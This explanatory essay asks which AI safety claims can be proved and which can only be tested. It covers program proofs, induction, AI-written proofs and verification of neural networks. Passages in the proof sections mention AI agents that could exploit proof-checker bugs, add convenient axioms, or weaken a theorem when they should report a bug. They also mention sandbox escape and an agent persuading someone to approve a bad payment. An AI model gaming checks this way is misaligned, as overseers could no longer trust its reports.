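# Which AI safety claims could in principle be proved and which only tested

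## What it means to prove or to test a safety claim

A safety claim states that a named system has a named property over a stated range of situations, with a stated certainty. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims when they release a model, regulators ask for them, and researchers argue about whether the evidence for them is any good. One claim might be that a program cannot leak a cryptographic key, another that a chatbot will not deceive its users, and another that a training method that works on current models will still work on stronger ones. Mathematical proof could settle some of these claims, while only observation bears on others. Neither proof nor observation can settle some claims as people usually word them.

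Part of the difficulty comes from how modern AI systems are made. A programmer writes an ordinary program as instructions, such as "if the password is wrong, refuse", so anyone who wonders why the program refused can find the line responsible. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also runs on a program, but that program is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds. What the model does depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts toward values that give better output on example data. No one wrote a rule for refusing into the weights, so there is no such line to find. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on products with machine-learned parts, says that such models have no meaningful functional specification and that it may be unclear what a "correct" output would be.

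### Proof

A proof shows that a conclusion must be true if the premises are. To prove that a system has a safety property, someone must first state the property in mathematical language, as a specification. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers, usually with a computer checking each step.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) worked through a program small enough to follow by hand. It finds the remainder when one whole number, *a*, is divided by another, *d*. The program starts with *r* equal to *a* and *dd* equal to *d*, then doubles *dd* until it exceeds *r*. Next it halves *dd*, subtracts *dd* from *r* if *dd* is no larger than *r*, and repeats these two steps until *dd* equals *d* again. With *a* = 23 and *d* = 5, *dd* doubles to 10, 20 and then 40. During the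 halving, the program subtracts only once, when *dd* is 20, so *r* ends at 3.

Running the program on 23 and 5 is a test. The proof covers every *a* of at least 0 and every *d* above 0, and it does so by following two facts that the program's steps leave intact:

- *r* always differs from *a* by a multiple of *d*, because the program only ever subtracts *d* times a power of two.
- From the top of the climb onward, *r* is at least 0 and less than *dd*. Halving *dd* leaves *r* below twice the new *dd*. If the new *dd* fits into *r*, subtracting it brings *r* below *dd*; if it does not fit, *r* was below *dd* already.

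When the program stops, *dd* equals *d*. So *r* is less than *d* and differs from *a* by a multiple of *d*, which is what "remainder" means.

Some people objected to Dijkstra that real machines do not have perfect arithmetic. He answered that a proof should state the properties it relies on. This proof relies on exact whole-number arithmetic between 0 and 2*a*. On a machine whose largest number is below 2*a*, the program may print the wrong answer even though the theorem is true.

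Anyone who applies a proof about a program to a real computer has to assume that the computer does arithmetic the way the proof requires. An assumption that links what people proved or tested to the real system in use is called a bridging premise, and it is nearly always empirical. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used this gap to attack the whole field of program verification. He argued that algorithms can be subjects of proof because they are logical structures, but that programs are causal things running on physical machines, so a completely reliable guarantee of how they perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

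The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replied that every application of mathematics to the world has the same gap. A theorem is about a mathematical model. It applies to the physical thing to the extent that the model fits, and the fit usually can't be proved. People who forget the difference between the model and the physical thing commit what Barwise called the Fallacy of Identification, and he thought people who verified programs were prone to it. But he thought their models were better than most, since engineers build computers and know rather well how they work.

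Fetzer was right that a theorem alone cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but that does not make the theorem worthless. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Paulson (2025) points out that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson also lists what programmers and verifiers commonly assume, including that the hardware, the operating system and the compiler (the tool that translates a program into machine instructions) work correctly, that no information leaks through side channels, and that nobody can break the encryption. Someone has to address each of these assumptions, though not necessarily by proof.

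### Testing

A test means running a system on chosen or sampled cases and observing what it does. If the conclusion is only about those cases, there is little to dispute. Usually people want a conclusion about cases nobody has run, which requires induction from the observed ones.

David Hume raised the standard objection to induction in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains it with Hume's example of bread. People expect the next loaf to be nourishing because all the similar-looking bread they have eaten was. Logic alone cannot justify this expectation, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Nor can the argument that the future has so far turned out like the past, because it assumes that this pattern will continue, which is the point in question. Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and attributed them to habit.

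Relying on test results to predict how a system will behave in use requires assuming that future cases will resemble those already tested, and the results alone cannot establish that. For some machines the assumption is reasonable. Paulson gives the example of a test drive, after which an experienced motorist can guess how a car will handle a steep hill. Software, in Paulson's comparison, is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

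The philosopher Karl Popper accepted Hume's objection to induction but argued that observation can still refute a theory. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book on scientific method, he wrote that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes an asymmetry between verification and falsification, since a single genuine black swan would refute that conclusion. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it survives severe tests, and people may keep such a theory for now.

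"This model never reveals the key" is a universal claim, like "all swans are white." One transcript containing the key refutes it, but no number of transcripts without the key proves it. An attacker's claim that *some* prompt makes the model reveal the key can be proved by a single success but not refuted by any number of failed attempts.

Refuting a claim is harder in practice than in logic. Popper (1959) conceded in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no theory is ever conclusively disproved, because its defenders can always say that the experiment was unreliable or the conflict only apparent. A developer faced with a leak can say that the checker misread the output or that the test was unrealistic, and sometimes the developer will be right. Popper's remedy, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was to agree beforehand which observations would count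 as a refutation.

Dijkstra reached a similar conclusion from engineering. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 possible ones would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. This is why he said that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

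This is a little too strong as a universal statement. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, notes that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. Dijkstra was concerned with cases where nobody can try them all and the tester looks only at the mechanism's inputs and outputs. His solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure, as in the remainder proof. In *Structured programming*, a working paper from August 1969, he says that he had stopped asking how to prove a given program correct and asked instead which program structures allow proofs without undue labour.

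A developer can read every weight in a trained model, so the model is not strictly a black box. But training does not aim at a structure that a person could reason about piece by piece, which is what Dijkstra wanted programmers to supply.

### The parts of a claim

Engineers who write formal safety arguments define a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, with limits on the uncertainty, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. This definition is in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, which takes it from a 2019 international standard. For AI, it helps to name the system separately, which gives four parts.

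The *system* might be a file of weights, those weights with a filter in front of them, or a product whose maker updates it every few weeks. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a property of the whole system that depends on its technical, physical and social context. A result about the weights does not automatically apply to the product.

The *property* is what the system is supposed to do or avoid. People tend to start with a very broad one. *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers could justify releasing advanced AI, has them break down the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into narrower claims, for example that the weights will not leave the server. It is much easier to say what would violate the narrower claim.

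The *range of situations* covers inputs, users, surroundings and time. The *certainty* may be that of a theorem, a statistical confidence level, or just someone's considered judgement.

Five questions then go a long way toward showing what sort of evidence could settle a claim:

1. Can anyone write the property as a specification?
2. Is there an exact description of the system?
3. Does the range of situations have a mathematical definition?
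4. Could any observation count against the claim?
5. What bridging premise remains?

If the answers to the first three questions are all yes, a proof is at least conceivable. If any of them is no but the fourth answer is yes, the claim calls for testing instead. If the fourth answer is also no, the claim usually needs rewording before anyone collects evidence. The fifth question applies in every case.

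### One claim in five wordings

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads confidential files, and its staff make five statements about the assistant that might all sound like the same reassurance.

| Wording | System | Property | Range | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It leaked no secret in 10,000 tests" | the version under test | no leak that the checker could spot | those 10,000 cases | that of a record |
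| "It leaks less than once in 1,000 cases like these" | the version under test | leak rate below 0.001 | the pool the cases came from | a statistical confidence |
| "This program cannot send the file" | the program that controls network access | no run sends the file's contents out | every input | that of a theorem |
| "It will not leak in use" | whatever version users have | no secret reaches the wrong person | all future use | unstated, sounds total |
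| "It can be trusted with secrets" | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

The claim that the assistant leaked nothing in 10,000 tests is only about those tests, so Hume's problem of induction does not arise. The claim could still be false, because if the checker searched only for a password's exact text and the assistant spelled it backwards, the log would not show the leak. The claim therefore assumes that the checker catches what people mean by a leak.

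Extending a test result to "cases like these" requires induction, which probability theory can partly support. If testers draw 10,000 cases independently and at random from a fixed pool, a system that leaks once in 1,000 cases will get through all of them without a leak less than once in 20,000 attempts. This is a theorem, but it assumes that the draw was random and that next month's cases will come from the same pool, which are both matters of fact. The answer to the fourth question also becomes more complicated, because a single leak does not refute a claim about a rate. Somebody has to decide how many leaks would, and Popper counted accepting or rejecting probability statements among the problems that agreed rules of method can help solve.

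The claim "this program cannot send the file" is about the ordinary code around the trained model, not the model itself, though this change of subject may go unnoticed. People can read that code, and its programming language has exact rules. "No run passes the file's contents to the network" is a specification, and it covers every possible input. The answer to each of the first three questions is therefore yes, and the proof rests on the kind of premises on Paulson's list, such as sound hardware, a sound compiler and no side routes. But the property is also narrower than before. An assistant that has read the file could reveal the secret by describing the contents in a reply to a customer, over a channel the program is supposed to leave open, and the proof would still hold.

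Customers probably care most about the claim "it will not leak in use". One leak would refute this claim, so it can be tested, but it can't be proved as it stands because "in use" has no mathematical definition. It covers future users, tools the company has not connected yet, and attackers who adapt after each failure. Tests can corroborate the claim in Popper's sense. To establish more than that, the company would have to replace it with narrower claims and argue that together they come close to the original.

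The claim "It can be trusted with secrets" is too vague to investigate because it doesn't specify which secrets the assistant should keep or from whom. It also leaves open whether the assistant should keep quiet if a file shows that someone is in danger. Two people could agree on everything the assistant has ever done and still disagree about whether it can be trusted, because that depends partly on what it ought to do, which is a value judgement. The rest of the claim becomes testable once someone specifies what behaviour would count as a betrayal.

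### Provable in principle, provable today

Some safety claims about trained models could in principle be proved by checking every case. One example is the claim that "no prompt of up to ten word-pieces makes this model print this password", where the model has fixed weights and fixed arithmetic and always picks the most likely next word-piece. There are finitely many such prompts, and the model always gives the same output for each, so trying them all would show whether the claim is true. In practice, there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^50 prompts of length ten alone. A computer that tried a billion billion of them each second would need about 10^32 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

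The claim can therefore be proved or refuted in principle, but nobody will ever do it by enumeration. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more generally that the safety question for a fixed finite system is, in the worst case, decidable but intractable. This means that a procedure that always reaches the right answer exists, but running it takes more resources than anyone has. A particular system may be easier than the worst case. Dijkstra's multiplier was also infeasible to check by enumeration, but he expected an argument from its structure to succeed. "Not provable today" is therefore a statement about current methods and computers, and it should include a date. Faster computers would not help to prove "It can be trusted with secrets", because that claim lacks a definition.

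Most claims that matter in practice combine a conditional that someone can prove with an empirical premise. For example, someone can prove that *if* the hardware follows its manual and the compiler translates faithfully, no input makes the program send the file. The premise that this hardware and this compiler do so is empirical. Barwise distinguished two kinds of support for such a premise. Sometimes people built the system and understand it well enough to explain why a mathematical model fits it. More often they only have a record of successful predictions. The weights of a trained network describe its calculations almost perfectly, but there is no comparable description of its users and the rest of its surroundings.

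People who prove things about software for a living still test it. Paulson asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what remains to test in seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with a proof covering all its functions. Klein's list included code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof leaves out, speed and timing, and whether the interface was what its designers intended. The last item checks the specification itself, which no proof that starts from that specification could do.

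This sort of testing can continue after release. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends proposals to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees, suggests monitoring a system while it runs to check that incoming observations still fit the mathematical model of its surroundings on which the guarantee depends. If they don't, the system shuts down or hands over to a trusted backup. Monitoring can therefore provide evidence against the bridging premise, provided that the mismatch appears in the monitor's measurements early enough to act on.

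## Machine-checked proofs about software

Claims about ordinary software are the easiest AI safety claims to prove. Programming languages and processors have exact rules, so "no input makes this program write outside its own memory" can be a specification. For decades the obstacle was the amount of work required. The seL4 kernel has only about 8,700 lines of code, yet *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that experts spent years on the specification before any proof mattered. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced large proofs about existing software in weeks.

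### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Lean and Rocq are widely used examples. The user writes definitions and a theorem, and a person or an AI supplies the proof. A small part of the proof assistant, called its kernel, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

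To verify Dijkstra's remainder program in Lean, someone describes the program and states the theorem that *r* ends up as the remainder of *a* divided by *d* whenever *a* ≥ 0 and *d* > 0. The proof breaks down into small obligations, such as showing that *r* is below *dd* again after each halving of *dd* and any subtraction that follows.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly has the program subtract only when *dd* is strictly smaller than *r*. On 23 and 5 it still gives 3. But the case where the program subtracts nothing now includes *r* being equal to *dd*, so the proof needs the statement "if *r* is at most *dd*, then *r* is less than *dd*". That is false, so the kernel will reject anything offered as a proof of it. On 10 and 5 the program answers 5 instead of 0, and it makes the same mistake whenever *d* divides a positive *a* exactly. A person would probably try such a case early on, but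 random testing with both numbers drawn between 1 and 2^32 would hit one only about once in 190 million attempts.

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is routine, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best jobs for language models. It does not matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Failing to find a proof shows much less than finding one, because the program may have a bug or the theorem may have a proof that nobody has found yet.

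### The trusted base

Some things still have to be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. Together they make up the trusted base. The Ethereum Foundation lists them for a project to verify SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes:

- the official description of what each instruction does on RISC-V, a family of processors
- the tools that translate this description, and SP1's own rules, into Lean
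- the wording of the theorems, and any axioms they rely on
- Lean's runtime (the code that executes programs written in Lean), if anyone runs such a program.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a serious bug in Lean's runtime, found by fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a compression library. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. The bug was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. It did not contradict the theorem about zlib because it was in the runtime, but anyone who runs the verified program also depends on the runtime.

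The kernel is also part of the trusted base. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that a language model exploited a kernel bug. An AI under pressure to get a proof accepted could also add a convenient axiom or change a definition to make the theorem easy to prove. Someone therefore has to check that the theorem in the finished files is the one requested and that its proof uses only permitted axioms.

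One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of a program's machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that such a proof doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler, and that the same method works for programs written in many languages. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, since people still have to trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

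### Proofs by AI in autumn 2026

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports on work with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each OSS-Fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes an input to the library. A passing test shows that none of the many inputs tried caused a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned this into a specification that requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

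According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. It also says the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Because these libraries already had fuzz tests, the discoveries are good evidence that the proofs added something the tests had not.

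EconoTimes lists several limits to the guarantee. It covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour. Most laptops and phones have other kinds of processor that run different machine code, so their owners still have to trust a compiler. Claude also patched bugs, so a proof about a repaired library does not cover the older version, which some people may still have installed. Claude found no proof for some entry points.

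The property is also weak, since a decompression library that never crashed but always returned the wrong file would satisfy it. OpenNET mentions one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

In November, Google DeepMind tried to prove a richer property, using the encrypted messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. An agent guided by people writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, using an exact description of AArch64, a 64-bit Arm instruction set. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the specification people have approved.

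The properties the agents had to prove included forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation can become private again after such a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which people can leave to the kernel to check. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine that people have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

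EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the limits of this result. The agents verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, and only for setting up and running one-to-one conversations. They left out key generation. If a phone generated keys that an attacker could guess, its messages would be exposed even though every theorem would still be true. The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is sound, and most concern attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum computer, but it is symbolic, meaning it treats encryption as unbreakable without the key.

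### An old dispute about program proofs

Long before AI could write proofs, computer scientists argued about whether proofs about programs were worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that they were not. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People come to trust a theorem because mathematicians read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in other work.
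2. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will do this for them.
3. Therefore such proofs do not earn the trust that theorems earn.

They also thought that a real program's specification would be about as long and complicated as the program itself, and that programs change so often that verifiers would have to keep starting over.

The usual reply is that a proof assistant gives us another reason to trust a proof. Premise 2 is even truer now, since nobody is going to read 6.5 million lines of Lean, but the proof assistant's kernel checks every line. Mathematicians can scrutinize the kernel instead, which is small and which thousands of other proofs also depend on. If that is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 describes only one way to find out that a proof has no gaps. The objection that programs keep changing is also much weaker now. When an AI can write a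 proof in weeks, starting again is practical, though someone still has to do it for each new version.

The complaint about specifications holds up better. The trusted part of the Signal work is 26,000 lines, about three times as long as seL4's own code. Someone has to read it, so the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described still matters. Keles observes that people trusted seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, partly because of peer review and the other verified systems built on them, yet both turned out to have bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people able to judge whether a theorem is worth proving has surely not grown as fast, so making proofs easier to produce may strengthen this part of the 1979 objection.

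Fetzer objected that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. This doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, who reads it or how much work it took, so AI doesn't affect the objection.

The gap has become smaller. A theorem about machine code needs no premise about the compiler. It assumes, roughly, that the processor carries out its instructions and the operating system behaves as described. Engineers can test the assumption about the processor by running the same instructions on the chip and on the mathematical model and comparing the results. They cannot run every sequence of instructions, and a chip can wear out, so Fetzer's conclusion still holds. But these assumptions are much narrower than "the program works", and, as Barwise argued, people who design processors have good reason to believe them.

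### A correct proof of the wrong property

A proof kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a firm that sells verification, think the hard part has therefore moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the model of the program.

FaithformBench, a 2026 test by Cornish and colleagues of AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean, includes the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A tool called Kimina turned the statement into a Lean theorem in which *x* is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3^*x* can never equal 5. In logic, an if-then statement whose "if" part can never be true counts as true whatever comes after the "then". Lean would therefore accept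 a proof of the theorem, and would also accept a proof that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 7.

The same thing can happen with a safety property. A proof might show that an AI agent never sends a file without approval, but rely on a model of the software in which the agent's outbox is always empty. The proof would be valid but would give no information about the real outbox. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement it is proving when it should report a bug.

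A formal model of a program can also turn out to describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database spread over several machines, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real code.

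In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents compared each copied function with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. One function, for example, counts the numbers in a range using arithmetic that wraps round to zero at 2^64. If the copy had used ordinary whole numbers, every theorem about it would have been about a function that Python does not run. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. The link between the copies and the real functions still rests on those tests and reviews, so a theorem that is certain for a copy may be only very likely to hold for Python.

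Specifications can also be tested. Asking for one value of *x* that satisfies 3^*x* = 5 would have exposed Kimina's mistake at once. The Signal team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and obtained machine-checked proofs that each one violated a security theorem. If the buggy versions had satisfied the theorems, the theorems would have been too weak. This is reassuring about similar bugs, but less so about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, which can't be tested this way.

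Some verifiers have responded by describing their results more carefully. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, says that his company is rewriting its documentation to describe more precisely what its verified libraries guarantee. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. That seems right, because "verified" on its own leaves out the property, the range of situations and the trusted base, and readers will tend to assume the proof covers more than it does.

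### AI safety claims of this kind

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and some important safety claims are only about that part. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society about what would do most for the security of AI systems. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, with the example of a mechanism that provably prevents a system from sending out data without authorisation. One author helps run a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that this recommendation could benefit the company. The ranking reflects what these experts think is worth doing, and is not evidence that anyone has done it for a large AI system.

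Rules about access are probably the best candidates for proof. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a small program that checks permissions. The specification could be that the program sends no payment unless a person has approved the same amount to the same recipient. A proof that the program meets this specification would cover every request the agent could make, including ones its developers never imagined, and could be written without understanding how the agent works. It would not rule out the agent persuading someone to approve a bad payment.

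Developers often run AI-written code inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to isolate the code from everything else. For a small kernel like seL4, one can prove that a program in one compartment cannot change memory outside it, even if the program was designed to escape. But many sandboxes rely on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and Anthropic and Theorem assumed a model of Linux's behaviour in their proofs. Attackers can also learn secrets from how long a computation takes, and a proof rules that out only if its model of the machine includes timing.

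The software that serves a model to its users is harder to verify. Its developers want to know that one customer's text never appears in another's answer, and that a malformed file cannot crash the server or let an attacker take it over. Both properties could in principle be proved, and the second is close to what Claude proved about the open-source libraries. But those proofs covered single-threaded programs on one modelled processor, whereas a model server handles many requests at once and does most of its arithmetic on graphics chips. Verifiers would need exact descriptions of those chips and of how simultaneous tasks can interfere with one another.

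Many servers pass each answer through a filter before the user sees it. Someone could prove that no answer reaches the user without the filter's approval, since this depends only on the order in which ordinary code runs. It is harder to prove that the filter recognises dangerous answers. The filter is usually a trained network, and even with an exact description of its arithmetic, someone would still have to define "dangerous".

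## Proofs and estimates about trained neural networks

People can prove statements about a trained filter, as Dijkstra did about his remainder program. But a trained network rarely has simple facts like the two that kept Dijkstra's proof short, so a proof usually has to follow the arithmetic through each unit. This works for narrow properties of fairly small networks, but the computation needed can rise very steeply with size. Some researchers look for structure inside a network that would shorten the proof. Others settle for estimates deduced from the weights.

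### How to prove a property of a network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a network verifier as a program that is given a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and has to show that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images that differ only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign. The forbidden outputs would be those that give the highest score to a label other than "stop sign".

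Many networks consist largely of simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, *z*), which means that it passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Here is a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, both between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the left-hand ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and so does the right-hand one. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but doesn't prove that *y* stays at or below 1.5. The bound is too loose because it allows for both ReLUs outputting 1 together, which would require *a* to be both larger and smaller than *b*.

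Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If *a* ≥ *b*, the right-hand ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1.
- If *a* < *b*, the left-hand ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so *y* ≤ 1. No smaller upper bound holds, because *y* = 1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

Bounding each ReLU with a straight line also works in this example. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, so *y* is at most (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2, which equals 1. Interval arithmetic replaced each ReLU with a pair of numbers and so lost the connection between them, whereas the lines keep *a* and *b* in the formula, where they cancel. In larger networks the bounds from lines are usually somewhat loose, so the best tools use lines and split only when the lines aren't enough.

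Interval arithmetic and straight-line bounds are sound, meaning they never certify a network that lacks the property. They are not complete, because they sometimes fail to certify a network that has it. Splitting on every ReLU makes a method complete but can take far too long.

### Why the work can double with each unit

Splitting on one ReLU creates two subproblems, and each may need a split on the next ReLU. Twenty ReLUs can therefore lead to about a million cases, and 300 to about 10^90.

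Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always quickly decided whether one exists would also quickly solve many other hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This obstacle is different from Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs.

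*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test set that shows why verification is hard. The test set's designer turned random logic formulas into ReLU networks. A network has an input that leads to a forbidden output exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes its formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve these formulas quickly.

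NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical cases can be much easier. Katz's team checked properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property they checked is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of about two minutes per question.

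The tools manage this by avoiding most of the 10^90 cases. Over a limited range of inputs, many ReLUs receive only positive or only negative numbers, so they need no split. And once the bounds settle a subproblem, the tool doesn't have to divide it further. For another test set in the competition, the designers deliberately countered this advantage by rewriting some networks to compute the same function with more ReLUs that can receive either positive or negative numbers. This makes the property harder to prove, so the difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the weights are arranged.

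### What current tools can prove

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track of the 2026 competition. It proved that the property holds in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on five of the test sets.

| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
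| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about a network. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 questions let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their attention mechanism, which is also central to language models, involves functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Their 200 test cases also exclude images that a simpler method could already handle, so 123 out of 200 is a score on fairly hard cases.

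Each image proof covers only small changes to one image, so a new photograph needs a new proof. Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this often reduces its accuracy. One classifier in the competition labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labelled 57% of ordinary images correctly, and the tool could complete proofs for 35%.

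These proofs also require trusting more software than proofs in Lean do. A network verifier that reports "proved" usually produces no proof that another program can check, so the whole tool has to be correct. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported "proved" for all 200 vision transformer questions. This is weak evidence that its answers were correct, because the designers of the questions had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, and a tool that wrongly approved everything might well receive no penalty. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

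Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a verifier called vibecheck over two months. It came second in the competition's main track, with no incorrect results.

Rounding is another difficulty. Many verification methods are based on exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round after almost every step, and different machines may round differently. Ladner and colleagues fixed one software version for checking counterexamples but concede that the result can still depend on numerical details when an output is extremely close to the limit. Applying a proof based on exact arithmetic to a deployed network assumes that rounding there does not matter. Engineers can check this assumption by adding a safety margin or using a method that accounts for rounding.

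### Properties nobody can specify

"The label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255" is a specification because it defines an exact set of inputs and an exact set of forbidden outputs. Choosing these sets is harder for even a simple claim about language.

One of the sentence classifiers in the table, for example, recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. Its designers took a question, generated many rewordings, and converted each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

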